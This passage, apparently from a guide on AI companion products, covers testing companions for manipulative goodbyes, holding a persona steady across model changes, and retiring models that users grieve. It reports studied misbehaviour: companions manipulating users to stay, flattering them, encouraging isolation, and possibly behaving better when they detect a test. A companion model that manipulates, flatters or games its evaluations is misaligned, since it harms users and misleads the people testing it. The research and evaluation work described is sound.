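- **The trials are independent.** Twenty runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.1, then 600 trials made up of 30 scenarios run 20 times each carry only as much information as 600 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 207 independent ones. The team would be back to a limit of roughly 1.5%. Writing more scenarios helps much more than repeating old ones.
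- **The scenarios resemble real use.** A test full of polite goodbyes gives no assurance about angry ones.
- **The judge catches every failure.** If it misses one in five, the team needs about 750 clean trials instead of 600. If it also wrongly flags some good replies, people have to check each flagged reply before it counts.
- **The product stays the same.** A new model, system prompt or filter means a new test.

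### How a product can pass and still manipulate

**Notifications and pricing.** Testers who only read chats will miss a templated marketing notification such as "Mara misses you", sent after a day's absence. They may also miss an app whose companion picks quarrels that users must pay to resolve, because the quarrels may look like moodiness in a transcript and a test account with unlimited messages never reaches the paywall. Testers should use ordinary free accounts on real phones, with notifications on, and leave the accounts unused for a day and then a week. The manual audit of five companion apps found many of its dark patterns this way.

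A twelve-turn test covers about one evening's chat, so it can miss tactics that appear after weeks. In one 36-turn trial, Singh and colleagues saw an older Grok model call the user "my beloved" and support the user's choice to live entirely for the model. To approximate long use, the team can fill test accounts with months of invented memories, unlock the higher relationship levels and repeat the same goodbye tests. It could also ask long-standing users for permission to test on copies of their accounts, since invented histories are probably tidier than real ones. Tests with simulated users still can't measure effects such as loneliness or lost sleep. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues stress that their scores describe what models do and can't show what happens to the people who use them.

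**Characters written by users.** A character platform may pass with its own characters and still host thousands that manipulate users because their creators wrote them that way. The provider can screen each character with 30 goodbyes, which gives a 96% chance of catching one that manipulates one time in ten. It can save the full test of 600 goodbyes for characters that it recommends or that become popular, since testing 10,000 characters in full would take six million conversations. It should repeat the screen whenever a creator edits a character.

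A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues took steps against this but couldn't rule it out. Copying the typos, short messages and odd hours of real users makes a test harder to spot, but the surest check is to compare the test results with the model's behaviour after launch.

### Monitoring after launch

The provider should release a new version to a small share of users first and score a random sample of real goodbyes from both versions. With about 770 goodbyes from each, it can detect a rise from 1% to 3%, the same as in the pre-launch test. It should take at most one goodbye per user, because several from the same person aren't independent. It's also worth sampling the heaviest users separately, since an average across all users can hide their results.

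These conversations are private, so the judge should run on the provider's own systems and keep only the counts where possible. Staff should read a conversation only if the user has agreed.

Judges can also become less accurate outside the laboratory. The software behind the barking dog matched the script in 92% of messages when the researchers chose it, but in only about 80% during the experiment. It caught roughly 87% of the scripted dark patterns and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the other messages. These error rates were tolerable when more than a third of the messages were manipulative by design. In a companion that manipulates in 1% of its replies, they would produce about 28 false alarms for every correct one. Trained reviewers should read a sample of the flagged replies and a few hundred unflagged ones before anyone withdraws a version because of a rising number of flags.

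## Keeping a persona consistent when the underlying model changes

A provider that has tested Mara thoroughly on one model has to repeat much of that testing when it replaces the model. Even if it copies her system prompt and every saved memory unchanged, long-standing users may notice within minutes that she sounds wrong. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, participants typically described Claude as nice and understanding but less spontaneous than their companion on GPT-4o.

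### Why the same text produces a different character

Mara's system prompt can't cover every situation, and where it doesn't apply, each model follows habits from its own training. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) gives an example in which several models were asked what HTTP stands for. All of them answered correctly, but GPT-5.5's answer was very brief, while the Claude and Mistral models were chattier and used more bold type and emojis.

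Models also respond differently to the same instructions. If the prompt says that Mara keeps her replies short, one model may always keep them short, while another writes longer ones when the user is upset. One model may discuss a murder in a film noir as Mara, while another refuses or adds a warning about violence.

Models also differ in how well they use memories. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same memory system and 300 questions about long past conversations in *AI YOU Town*. Average scores ranged from 0.296 for a small open model to 0.641 for the best model. A new model could therefore receive the note about the user's sister and fail to use it.

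The underlying model may even determine most of Mara's advice. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compared two characters that ran on the same model and differed only in their persona. When asked about a friend's weak novel, they sounded clearly different but gave much the same advice. When asked about a colleague who takes credit for the user's work, the more sceptical character added precautions, such as keeping records before going to a manager. The comparison is small, but it suggests that a new model could change Mara's advice even if her sense of humour stays the same.

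### Drift, variation between sessions and version changes

When a user says that his companion has changed, he may mean that it changed during one long conversation, that it differs from one evening to the next, or that it has been different since a model update. The provider needs to know which, because going back to the old model fixes only the last problem.

**Within a conversation.** In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. They cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the same test questions at each. The characters' style and knowledge faded, and the models broke character more often. This happened faster when users wanted help with tasks than when they asked the character about itself. The models' scores on personality tests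 also moved closer to their scores without a persona. All of the conversations still fit in the models' context windows. If every model drifts towards its own default personality, Mara will drift towards a different one after a migration.

In the same experiment, models playing a character were initially more likely to go along with harmful requests than the same models without one, and they became safer as the character faded. Preventing this drift may therefore preserve that weakness, so the provider should repeat its safety tests late in the conversation after adding any method from this section.

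Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, used a method based on police interrogation to test whether personas keep their facts straight. They questioned 63 people and eight groups of ten personas. Each session began with ten questions about age, work and family, continued with 40 follow-ups that built on earlier answers, and ended with the first ten again. The software also searched the web for the schools, employers and places mentioned in the answers. Overall, no group of personas did as well as the people.

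The researchers then asked each persona the ten opening questions in a new session with no history. DeepPersona, a research system that generates detailed character profiles, scored 0.92 for consistency between the sessions. Character.AI scored 0.55, so its characters gave matching answers to little more than half the questions.

The gap doesn't show that DeepPersona's method is better than Character.AI's, because DeepPersona and the four groups closest to it all ran on the same Gemini model, while Character.AI used its own closed system and characters based on real public figures. By design, the test also doesn't measure speaking style, so it wouldn't detect a problem if Mara gave her age correctly every night but sounded like a different woman each time.

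Models released under the same name can differ considerably in personality. Findeis and colleagues sent 500 prompts to successive Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models released over about a year, and had a judge model compare each reply with GPT-4o's, one trait at a time. Personality was least stable across the ChatGPT models. They also compared the public version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with the version entered in a popularity ranking. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference, the ranking version scored 0.97 for being longer and 0.95 for being more enthusiastic.

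A model can also change without an announced update. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that tests of the same model through the same interface can give completely different results only months apart. The provider should rerun its persona tests about once a month, even if it believes nothing has changed.

### When the persona is remembered but no longer speaks

In February 2026 an always-on AI agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting as if Paul were somebody else. It had just completed a series of "heartbeats", automatic checks for pending tasks. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the fault to the surrounding software, which put Paul's persona in the system prompt only when a session began. On later turns the model still received the whole conversation, but not the persona. In one logged test, the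 system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 between the first turn and the second.

Fraile Navarro reproduced this in 60 sessions, each with one to 15 heartbeats followed by the original greeting. In 20 sessions the software sent the persona on every turn, and nothing went wrong. In the other 40 it sent the persona only at the start, and 37 failed in some way, such as the model treating Paul as a third party. One heartbeat was enough to cause a failure, and adding more didn't raise the failure rate.

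In the original incident, the user contradicted the agent, which then seemed to return to normal. The same correction restored normal conversation in 13 of the 37 failed sessions. Fraile Navarro then asked recovered agents, including some from a further set of sessions, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, and most of the others said they were Claude. Fraile Navarro calls this latent identity reversion, because the chat looks normal even though the model has returned to its default identity. All 17 agents that had received the persona on every turn answered as Paul, though they also mentioned the underlying model.

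Restoring the persona to the system prompt fixed the problem in all ten sessions. A rich conversation with a person could also maintain the persona for a while after it was gone from the prompt, and the problem occurred in none of 20 such sessions. The study covers one model and one software set-up. Fraile Navarro revised the scoring of the identity question after raters disagreed, but the original scoring gave almost the same result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17).

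A companion should admit to being an AI, so "I'm Claude" isn't a lie. The danger for the user is that the missing text also contained Mara's limits and her rules for goodbyes, and nobody reading the chat would notice that they were gone. Two simple checks would catch this. The software can record the length of the system prompt on every request and raise an alarm when it drops, and testers can end each test conversation by asking who is speaking, especially after a resumed session or an automatic notification. Such faults are more likely during a migration because engineers often change the surrounding software along with the model.

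### Methods for holding a persona steady

| Method | What the provider does | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Keeps using one dated version of the model | Misses improvements, including safety fixes | The supplier withdraws the version |
| Persona in the prompt | Describes the character, with sample replies, and sends this every time | More text to process for each reply | Fades in long chats, and each model reads it differently |
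| Memory anchor | Has a model rewrite a summary of the persona every few turns | Extra model calls | Can write the drift into the summary |
| External memory governance | Stores, dates and retrieves memories outside the model, then makes the model check them | Engineering work and human review | Weaker models don't follow the procedure |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on the character's replies | Training data, and new training for each model | Can copy old faults or make replies evasive |
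| Steering | Adjusts the model's activations while it runs | Access to the model's internals | Can flatten the character along with the fault |

**Pinning**, which means staying on one version of a model, is the simplest method and delays the switch to a new one. Fraile Navarro used one dated version of Claude Opus 4.5 throughout so that a silent update couldn't affect the results. A companion provider can do the same if its supplier offers dated versions, and it can keep an open-weight model for as long as it likes. But even a compressed copy of the same model needs a new test. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that compares versions of text classifiers, which are much simpler than companions. The tool flagged 16 unwanted changes across three updates, one of them after quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Pinning also doesn't prevent drift within a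 conversation.

**Writing the persona in the prompt** works better if the provider repeats it during the conversation. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Repeating the full persona partway through reduced drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. Waiting until software detected drift worked no better than following a fixed schedule.

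A third approach did much better, cutting drift by 87%. A second model identified which behaviours had faded or grown too strong and wrote a specific correction. For Mara, this might be "You have ended your last four replies with a question. You rarely do." The 87% figure probably overstates the benefit, because the second model was given scores on the same questions that the judges used to measure drift. This was also the only approach with a specific correction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the wording.

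AI YOU Town, a prototype world of digital twins, gives each persona a **memory anchor**, a short text containing its identity, speaking style, values, limits and recent promises. Every ten turns, a model rewrites the anchor from the old version and the latest conversation. The character works from the anchor and recent messages instead of the full history. Over 100 turns, a judge model rated the fidelity of eight fictional characters at 4.48 out of 5 with the anchor and 3.61 with a fixed prompt. In a group game involving accusations and persuasion, the anchor reduced personality changes on three of four models, but not on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

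Lin and colleagues compared the anchor with a fixed prompt plus the whole conversation, so some of the gain may come from giving the model less text to process. They haven't tested the anchor in a long study with real users. The rewriting is also risky because, if Mara has gushed for ten turns, the model may record gushing as her style and make it permanent. The provider should lock her core traits and let the model update only promises and recent events.

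**External memory governance** tries to keep the relationship's history intact while models come and go. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heterogeneous Temporal Memory Governance Framework for Long-Term LLM Persona Consistency*, call their system ARPM. It works in five steps:

1. Keep background knowledge and past conversations in separate stores, so that an old document doesn't crowd out something the user said yesterday.
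2. Search both by meaning, and the background store by exact words as well.
3. Favour recent material, then arrange what was found in date order without rewording it.
4. Make the model write a short analysis of which passages support its answer before it replies.
5. Log every step, so that people can find out where a mistake came from.

The third step multiplies each memory's relevance by a weight, with these default settings:

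weight = e^(−rounds since then / 20) × e^(−hours since then / 168)

A memory from a week and 20 exchanges ago keeps about 14% of its original score, and one from 30 days and 100 exchanges ago keeps about 0.01%. This decay works for minor details, such as what the user had for lunch yesterday, but a companion would need to exempt facts that should never fade, such as the death of the user's father.

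Zhao and colleagues passed one persona through about ten models over 183 rounds, periodically clearing the conversation and placing the persona's memories among 5.1 million characters of unrelated fiction. Several large general models kept the persona's tone and history well. The small Qwen2.5-7B did badly, and its analyses scored 36 for reasonableness, compared with mostly 82–93 for the early general models. MiniMAX-M2-Her, a model made for role-play, scored 24 and became theatrical. A provider shouldn't assume that the best model for role-play will also be the best at continuing an existing persona. But each model took over at a different point in one long sequence, so the test can't rank them fairly.

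Checking such a system takes people's time. In a separate test with heavy noise, automatic scoring accepted 44% of answers, while reviewers who read the evidence accepted 80%. A team relying on the automatic score would have greatly overestimated how often the memory system failed.

**Fine-tuning** trains the character into the model itself. *EduPersona* (2025), which trained models to play school students, found that three models reached almost the same consistency afterwards, between 0.833 and 0.841. That similarity makes fine-tuning appealing when a product changes models. In *Point of Order* (2025), which simulated civic meetings, fine-tuning cut one measure of drift from 0.128 to 0.080 on average, but it helped in only 12 of 18 comparisons.

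PICON's results are a reason not to rely on such figures. Its two fine-tuned groups had the lowest overall scores. One of them, Consistent LLM, came from a project that had reduced inconsistency by more than 55% in its own tests, yet it scored only 0.31 between sessions. It rarely contradicted itself, mainly because it gave a proper answer to only about a fifth of the questions. A consistency test should count evasive and irrelevant replies as well as contradictions.

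**Steering** changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, as in the warmth experiment. Anthropic's persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can build one from a plain description of a trait. It generates replies with and without the trait, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The provider can also watch for drift by measuring the activations along the vector without changing them.

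In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction in a model's activations that separates its default assistant persona from the other characters it can play. They recorded the activations of three open-weight models in 275 roles and subtracted the average across roles from the default assistant's average. Coding conversations kept the models near the assistant end of this axis, while emotional confessions and questions about the AI's inner life moved them away from it. One model that had drifted told an increasingly isolated user, "I will be with you forever".

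Their remedy, activation capping, sets a floor:

new activations = old activations − v × min(p − τ, 0)

Here v is the assistant direction, p is the model's current position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. The formula raises p to τ if it falls below τ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that used a role to draw them out, and it did not lower scores on tests of ability.

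A cap could remove Mara's dry humour along with the dangerous drift, because "sarcastic" and "irreverent" were among the traits least like the default assistant in the Llama model. Lu and colleagues didn't measure this. The vectors are also specific to one model, so the provider has to recompute them after every migration. It can't use them at all on a model that it reaches only through a supplier's interface.

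Most providers should start with a good prompt, scheduled reminders and a memory store that they control. They should also pin the old model version while they test the new one. Fine-tuning and steering make sense mainly for companies that run an open model themselves and have the resources to test for side effects.

### Routing sensitive chats to another model

A companion can change models in the middle of a conversation. Some products use a router, software that checks each message and sends sensitive ones to a different model, usually a more careful one. OpenAI began doing this with some ChatGPT conversations in September 2025. This is a sound approach, because emotional disclosure was among the things that moved models away from their safer default behaviour in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

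However, Mara may seem like a different person just when the user confides in her. Routers also make mistakes. If one wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages and he sends 30 in an evening, the chance of at least one needless switch is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. At a 1% error rate it is still 26%. If the software switches back after each flagged message, Mara's manner could change several times in a night for no reason he can see.

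The provider should treat the second model as another version of Mara, give it the same prompt and memories, and run the same persona tests on it. Once the second model takes over, it should stay in use until the conversation has clearly moved on from the difficult subject. Mara doesn't have to keep joking in a crisis. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* describes a character that offered to step out of character if the user's problem was real, and counts this as appropriate adaptation rather than inconsistency. If no available model can handle a crisis in Mara's voice, a plain message from the app itself is better than a poor imitation of her.

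### Traits that should not survive the move

A perfect copy of the old Mara would include her faults. If she praised bad ideas, begged users to stay or went along with dangerous plans, the provider shouldn't teach the new model to do the same. But it also shouldn't assume that everyone who complains just misses the flattery, because users may be right that her humour has gone.

The team can describe the persona's voice and conduct in separate documents. The voice document covers humour, vocabulary, tastes and history, which the new model should match to the old version. The conduct document covers what the persona does when a user is wrong, wants to leave or may be in danger. In those situations, the new model should follow the provider's current rules, regardless of what the old version did.

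Suppose a user tells Mara that he wants to leave his new job and spend his savings on opening a cinema. The old Mara might have replied, "At last, a man with taste. Do it." A new one could say:

> "I'd be there every night, and you'd still go broke. Have you shown anyone the numbers?"

In this reply, the companion is just as dry and fond of films, but she no longer encourages the user to risk his savings. If the team can write such a reply, the flattery wasn't essential to her character.

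The hard case is a user who says that his companion always took his side and that this made her who she was. She can stay loyal by taking his interests seriously and siding with him against a bullying manager, without agreeing that he should send the manager an abusive email.

A new model may still flatter users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that ChatGPT-5 pushed back more and flattered less than GPT-4o, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn. Sycophancy and warmth rose together in the warmth experiment, so removing sycophancy can affect warmth, and the team should measure both before and after any correction. It should also remove flattering and unsafe replies from old transcripts before using those transcripts as examples or training data.

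### Moving Mara to a new model

Suppose Mara's supplier will withdraw her model in four months. The provider first saves everything that makes up the current version: the model's exact name, system prompt, filters, memory software and settings. It then chooses 100 reference conversations and keeps them unchanged while comparing the old and new versions. *Alteron* stores a digital fingerprint of its test set so that anyone can check that both versions were tested on the same material.

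The conversations should include ordinary chat, old memories, disagreements, goodbyes, long evening sessions, signs of crisis and any past failures that users reported. The team can write them or use real ones with the users' permission. Each ends with a user's message, and both models write the next reply. In half of them, the earlier replies should come from the old model, as they will for existing users after the switch. The other half should start afresh on each model, because a new model may copy the old Mara's voice from her earlier replies and lose it once those replies are gone.

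Reviewers who don't know which model wrote a reply give it a pass or fail on four questions:

- **Facts:** does it fit Mara's history and what the user has told her?
- **Voice:** would someone who knows her recognise her?
- **Boundaries:** does it keep to her limits, including the rules for goodbyes?
- **Safety:** does it avoid flattery and harmful advice, and respond properly to danger?

The new model doesn't have to reproduce the old model's wording. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of tests that check for broken constraints rather than identical text, and rerunning them whenever the model, the prompts or the retrieval software changes.

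The team should also run the old model twice. If reviewers fail 10% of the old Mara's replies on voice, nobody can expect the new one to pass every time. Here are some invented results, with limits that the team set in advance.

| Replies that passed, out of 100 | Old model | New model | Minimum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 94 | 98 | 92 | Pass |
| Voice | 90 | 74 | 85 | Fail |
| Boundaries | 92 | 98 | 95 | Pass |
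| Safety | 88 | 98 | 95 | Pass |
| Average | 91 | 92 | None | Not used |

The average rose by one point, but the new version lost much of Mara's voice. With 100 replies from each model, the margin of error on that 16-point fall is about ten points either way, so the loss is real but its size is uncertain. The minimums for boundaries and safety don't depend on the old model's scores because the old model would have failed on both.

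The average can obscure a change in Mara's voice, as one pair of replies shows. A user reports that he fell asleep halfway through a film Mara had recommended. The old Mara asks, "Which half? One of them is quite good." The new one writes, "That's completely understandable! You've had such a long week at your new job. Would you like me to suggest something lighter?" The second reply gets his job right, is kind and does no harm. It would pass on three of the four questions, but it would not sound like Mara to anyone who knew her.

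Scoring individual traits, as Findeis and colleagues do, helps the team find what went wrong. If the new replies are longer, more enthusiastic and full of questions, the team can add sample replies to the prompt and an instruction such as "Mara doesn't reassure people who haven't asked for it." The team then tests the revised prompt on new conversations, because it may have tuned the prompt to suit the first hundred.

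The provider then asks 200 long-standing users who volunteer to read one pair of replies each, one from each model, in random order and without labels, and say which sounds like Mara. Asking which they prefer would reward flattery. If they can't tell the versions apart, about half will choose the old one. The team might require 95% confidence that the true share is below 60%, so at most 106 of the 200 could pick the old model. Even a perfect copy would fail this test about one time in five, so a larger panel would be fairer. The pairs shouldn't include replies in which the old Mara flattered users or acted clingy, or users may identify her by the faults the provider meant to remove.

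These 100 conversations are too few to establish safety. Even if none of them showed a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, so the new version also has to pass the much larger tests for manipulation and crisis handling.

If the new model passes every test, the provider sets the limits that would trigger a return to the old one and warns users about the change. It then releases the new model in stages, for example to 1% of users, then 10%, 50% and everyone, with at least a week at each stage. It should move whole accounts so that nobody switches back and forth between the old Mara and the new one. At each stage, it checks the same four scores, complaints that Mara seems different, and the results for its heaviest users.

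Restoring the old model may not fully restore the old Mara, because the new version will have written summaries into the memory store, and these may describe the user or Mara in ways that change how the old version behaves. The software should label each entry with the version that wrote it and keep the original messages, so that the provider can restore the old Mara without losing her memory of the past week. The provider also has to finish the staged release well before the supplier's deadline for retiring the old model, because it can't switch back after that.

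## Planning model changes and shutdowns that users will feel as a loss

Even if the new Mara passes every test, some of her users will feel that the companion they knew is gone. A provider can't prevent all of that grief, but it can avoid adding to it the way Replika did in 2023, when it changed its companions overnight.

### Replika's February 2023 update

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users worldwide without warning. Companions that had flirted back the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why this happened or how long it would last, and volunteer moderators on Reddit began posting links to suicide hotlines. On 24 March the company let people who had signed up before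 1 February return to the earlier version.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023 and used software to classify each post's mood. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Posts that mentioned mental health problems, with phrases such as "I want to die", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The mood hadn't worsened like this in the same weeks of 2022, or after a later Replika update that added a feature.

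The researchers also read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled as sad. Sixty were about changes in the companion and 40 were about losing it altogether, although the app was still running and nobody's companion had been deleted. De Freitas and colleagues explain this as identity discontinuity, the user's perception that the companion is no longer the same one after a change. They cite research in which people relied more on moral character and personality than on memory when judging whether someone was still the same person. When a provider changes a companion, preserving its manner may therefore matter more than preserving its saved memories.

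Forum posts can't establish what caused the distress, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had turned cold and rejected them, and others read that it hadn't changed. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original. On a 100-point scale, mourning after the cold update averaged 51 among users who couldn't go back and 39 among those who could. When nothing had changed, offering a way back raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change. It is worth offering this option after a noticeable change, but not after every routine update.

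An update presented as an improvement can also make users feel a loss. In a further experiment with 302 users, mourning averaged 14 when nothing changed, 21 when the companion only became better at understanding language, and 40 when its new abilities let it be in love with 600 other users at once. The updates were imagined, so people may react more or less strongly to a real one.

### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

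On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Most users lost access to GPT-4o immediately. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought the model back as an option for paying customers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT permanently on 13 February.

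In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time and preferred the model's warmth. It had since given its newer models more personality and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people use. OpenAI didn't give safety as a reason in the announcement, although it had earlier listed a reduction in "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

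The 0.1% figure is a good argument about cost, but it measures users' loss poorly. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people. The figure also leaves out anyone who talked to GPT-4o a few evenings a week but not on the day counted, and it doesn't measure how much the model mattered to those who kept choosing it.

Wu collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag, written between August 2025 and March 2026, and had a language model sort them. About 22,900 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to the changes, and some gave two:

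- 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship.
- 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies.
- 29% appealed to users' rights.
- 28% argued that nothing else was an adequate replacement.

The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, so they explain why campaigners objected but not how many users agreed with them.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment, and 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks. One person whose companion was called Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wished for "a chance to say goodbye". Posts that described the change as forced or imposed were much more likely than the others to demand rights (52% against about 15%), but no more likely to express grief. There were only 31 such posts. Giving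 users a choice may therefore calm a protest without doing much to ease grief.

After the retirement, users kept their old conversations, but newer models replied in them, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. For someone with a companion, this was the same problem as at Replika, with the history intact but a different character replying. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) quotes users calling GPT-4o's successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, seven weeks longer than everyone else, but people who talk to a companion every night also need time to replace it.

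### Thirty disruptions compared

Replika and GPT-4o are famous cases, and they may be unusually bad ones. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of disruptions, meaning changes by the provider that alter or end an ongoing relationship with a companion. They searched for news about 79 apps with at least a million downloads each, and about companion services that had closed. They found 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026.

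| What changed | Disruptions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A service, character or model disappeared | 11 | The companion app Soulmate closed |
| A new underlying model replaced the old one | 4 | Character.AI users found their characters repetitive and inconsistent after an update |
| A feature disappeared | 1 | Replika removed erotic role-play |
| Users got less time, fewer messages or a shorter history | 7 | Chai showed some users only their last 14 days of chat |
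| The range of permitted conversation narrowed | 5 | Character.AI restricted romance for teenagers |
| One way of reaching the companion disappeared | 2 | SpicyChat left Apple's App Store |

Safety or compliance was a reason for 15 of the disruptions, commercial or organisational trouble for 11, and ordinary product development for five. One disruption had two reasons. The safety and compliance group includes copyright claims and app-store rules as well as measures to protect children.

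To estimate the effect on users, Do and colleagues analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of the disruptions, from 90 days before each one to 14 days after. Software classified each text for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and scored the emotional tone of words associated with grief. The researchers then used an interrupted time series, a method that projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far the real figures depart from it:

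expected level = baseline + earlier trend + control forums + jump + change in trend × days since the disruption

The last two terms apply only once the disruption has begun. The control forums were about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. If people in those forums also became more anxious that week, perhaps because of bad news, the model attributes less of the rise to the disruption. It estimates all 19 disruptions together, so the estimates for those with little data also draw on data from the others.

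For a disruption with average risk factors, the odds of a text expressing anxiety jumped by 10.1%, of expressing suicidal thoughts by 11.5%, and of expressing stress by 5.8%. These increases are relative, so if 2% of texts had expressed suicidal thoughts beforehand, the share would rise to about 2.2%. The emotional intensity of grief-related language rose by 0.23 standard deviations. The estimates for suicidal thoughts and grief are less certain than the others because their 95% intervals include zero. Stress then fell by about 0.4% a day, fast enough to cancel the jump in roughly 15 days.

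Do and colleagues rated each disruption high or low on four risk factors. The last column compares disruptions rated high on each factor with those rated low, holding the other factors constant. The percentages again refer to odds.

| Risk factor | Rated high if | Disruptions rated high, out of 30 | Difference in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | Users lose something that sustained the relationship | 22 | Larger jumps in suicidal expression (45.6%), loneliness (35.2%), stress (12.3%) and depression (9.7%) |
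| Lack of transition support | Users get no practical help, such as an export, a refund or continued access | 22 | Larger jumps in loneliness (49.2%) and depression (7.7%) |
| Poor communication | Users don't learn beforehand what will change and when | 20 | No difference at first, but depression then rose by an extra 1.4% a day |
| Vulnerable users | The change directly affects a group such as children or people with a mental illness | 9 | None detected |

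Oddly, where relational discontinuity was high, grief-related language was more intense but also more positive. In the Replika study, posts that the software labelled joyful also increased after the update, but many of these were nostalgic, affectionate or ironic. The same may be true of the positive language here.

These figures describe the language of whole forums, so they can't show that any individual became ill. People who don't normally post may do so when something goes wrong, which would change the average even if nobody's health changed. The software may also mistake talk of a companion's "death" for talk of suicide. The researchers included disruptions short of a complete loss of access only if they found evidence of a negative reaction, so the results probably exaggerate the effect of a typical change. The two weeks studied after each disruption are too short to show whether people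 recovered. The study found no difference for vulnerable users, but this is weak evidence because it compared only 19 disruptions.

The ratings also have a weakness that matters for Mara. Do and colleagues rated three of the four changes of underlying model as low in relational discontinuity because users could still do everything they could before. But in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a colder manner alone made people mourn. A provider that uses these ratings should therefore also count a recognisable change in the companion's voice as discontinuity.

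### Soulmate, Moxie and the value of a warning

When the Soulmate app shut down in 2023, it gave its users about a week's notice and no practical help. Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of them. According to Do and colleagues, many described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death, and many tried to recreate their companion on another service. Lai, who also discusses the survey, explains that users were more likely to try this if they thought of the companion as something portable, such as an idea or a set of data. Those who thought it belonged to that app were more likely to grieve it as dead.

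Moxie was a $799 robot that used AI to chat with children aged five to ten. After a funding round collapsed, its maker, Embodied, announced that it would close, and parents posted videos of crying children saying goodbye, as Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* reported. *RIP Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies design a robot's introduction to a family carefully but pay far less attention to its departure. The study recommends clear communication, emotional closure and ways to preserve some continuity. Embodied released OpenMoxie, software intended to keep the robot's basic functions working without the company's servers. *I Don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 72 Americans about who is responsible when such a bond breaks, and proposes that responsibility be shared.

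Do and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Gahui Kim and colleagues ended people's immersive conversations with an AI either suddenly or after a warning. People who had been warned felt less loss, and the difference was greatest among those who were most attached. In the forum data, by contrast, poor communication made no immediate difference. But Do and colleagues rated communication only as adequate or inadequate, and counted Soulmate's one week's notice as adequate, so their data don't measure the effect of two or three months' notice.

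Before banning open-ended chat for under-18s, Character.AI gave several weeks' warning and temporarily limited their chats to two hours a day. *"Death" of a Chatbot* describes the ban as much needed, but reports that some users experienced it as "absolute hell". Users can evidently still find a loss painful when a company warns them and reduces their access gradually.

### A plan for retiring a model

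Suppose Mara's supplier will switch off her current model on 30 April, and her provider learns this at the start of January.

| When | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| January | Rates the change, and tests and adjusts the new version |
| 9 February | Announces the dates and the reason, and opens the export |
| 2 to 29 March | Moves users to the new model in stages, with an option to go back |
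| 23 April | Ends access to the old model, a week before the supplier's deadline |
| Until late May | Keeps extra support staff and watches for distress |

To **rate the change**, the provider goes through Do and colleagues' four factors, adding the results of the voice test to the first. The provider should have begun planning before it launched Mara. Knox and colleagues count vulnerability to a product's closure among the harmful traits of companions, which makes it part of the original design. A contract that guarantees six months' notice from the supplier may help users more than anything the provider can do in April.

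**The announcement** should come as soon as the provider can give firm dates and describe the replacement. A vague warning in January would mainly give people something to dread. The company should write in its own name:

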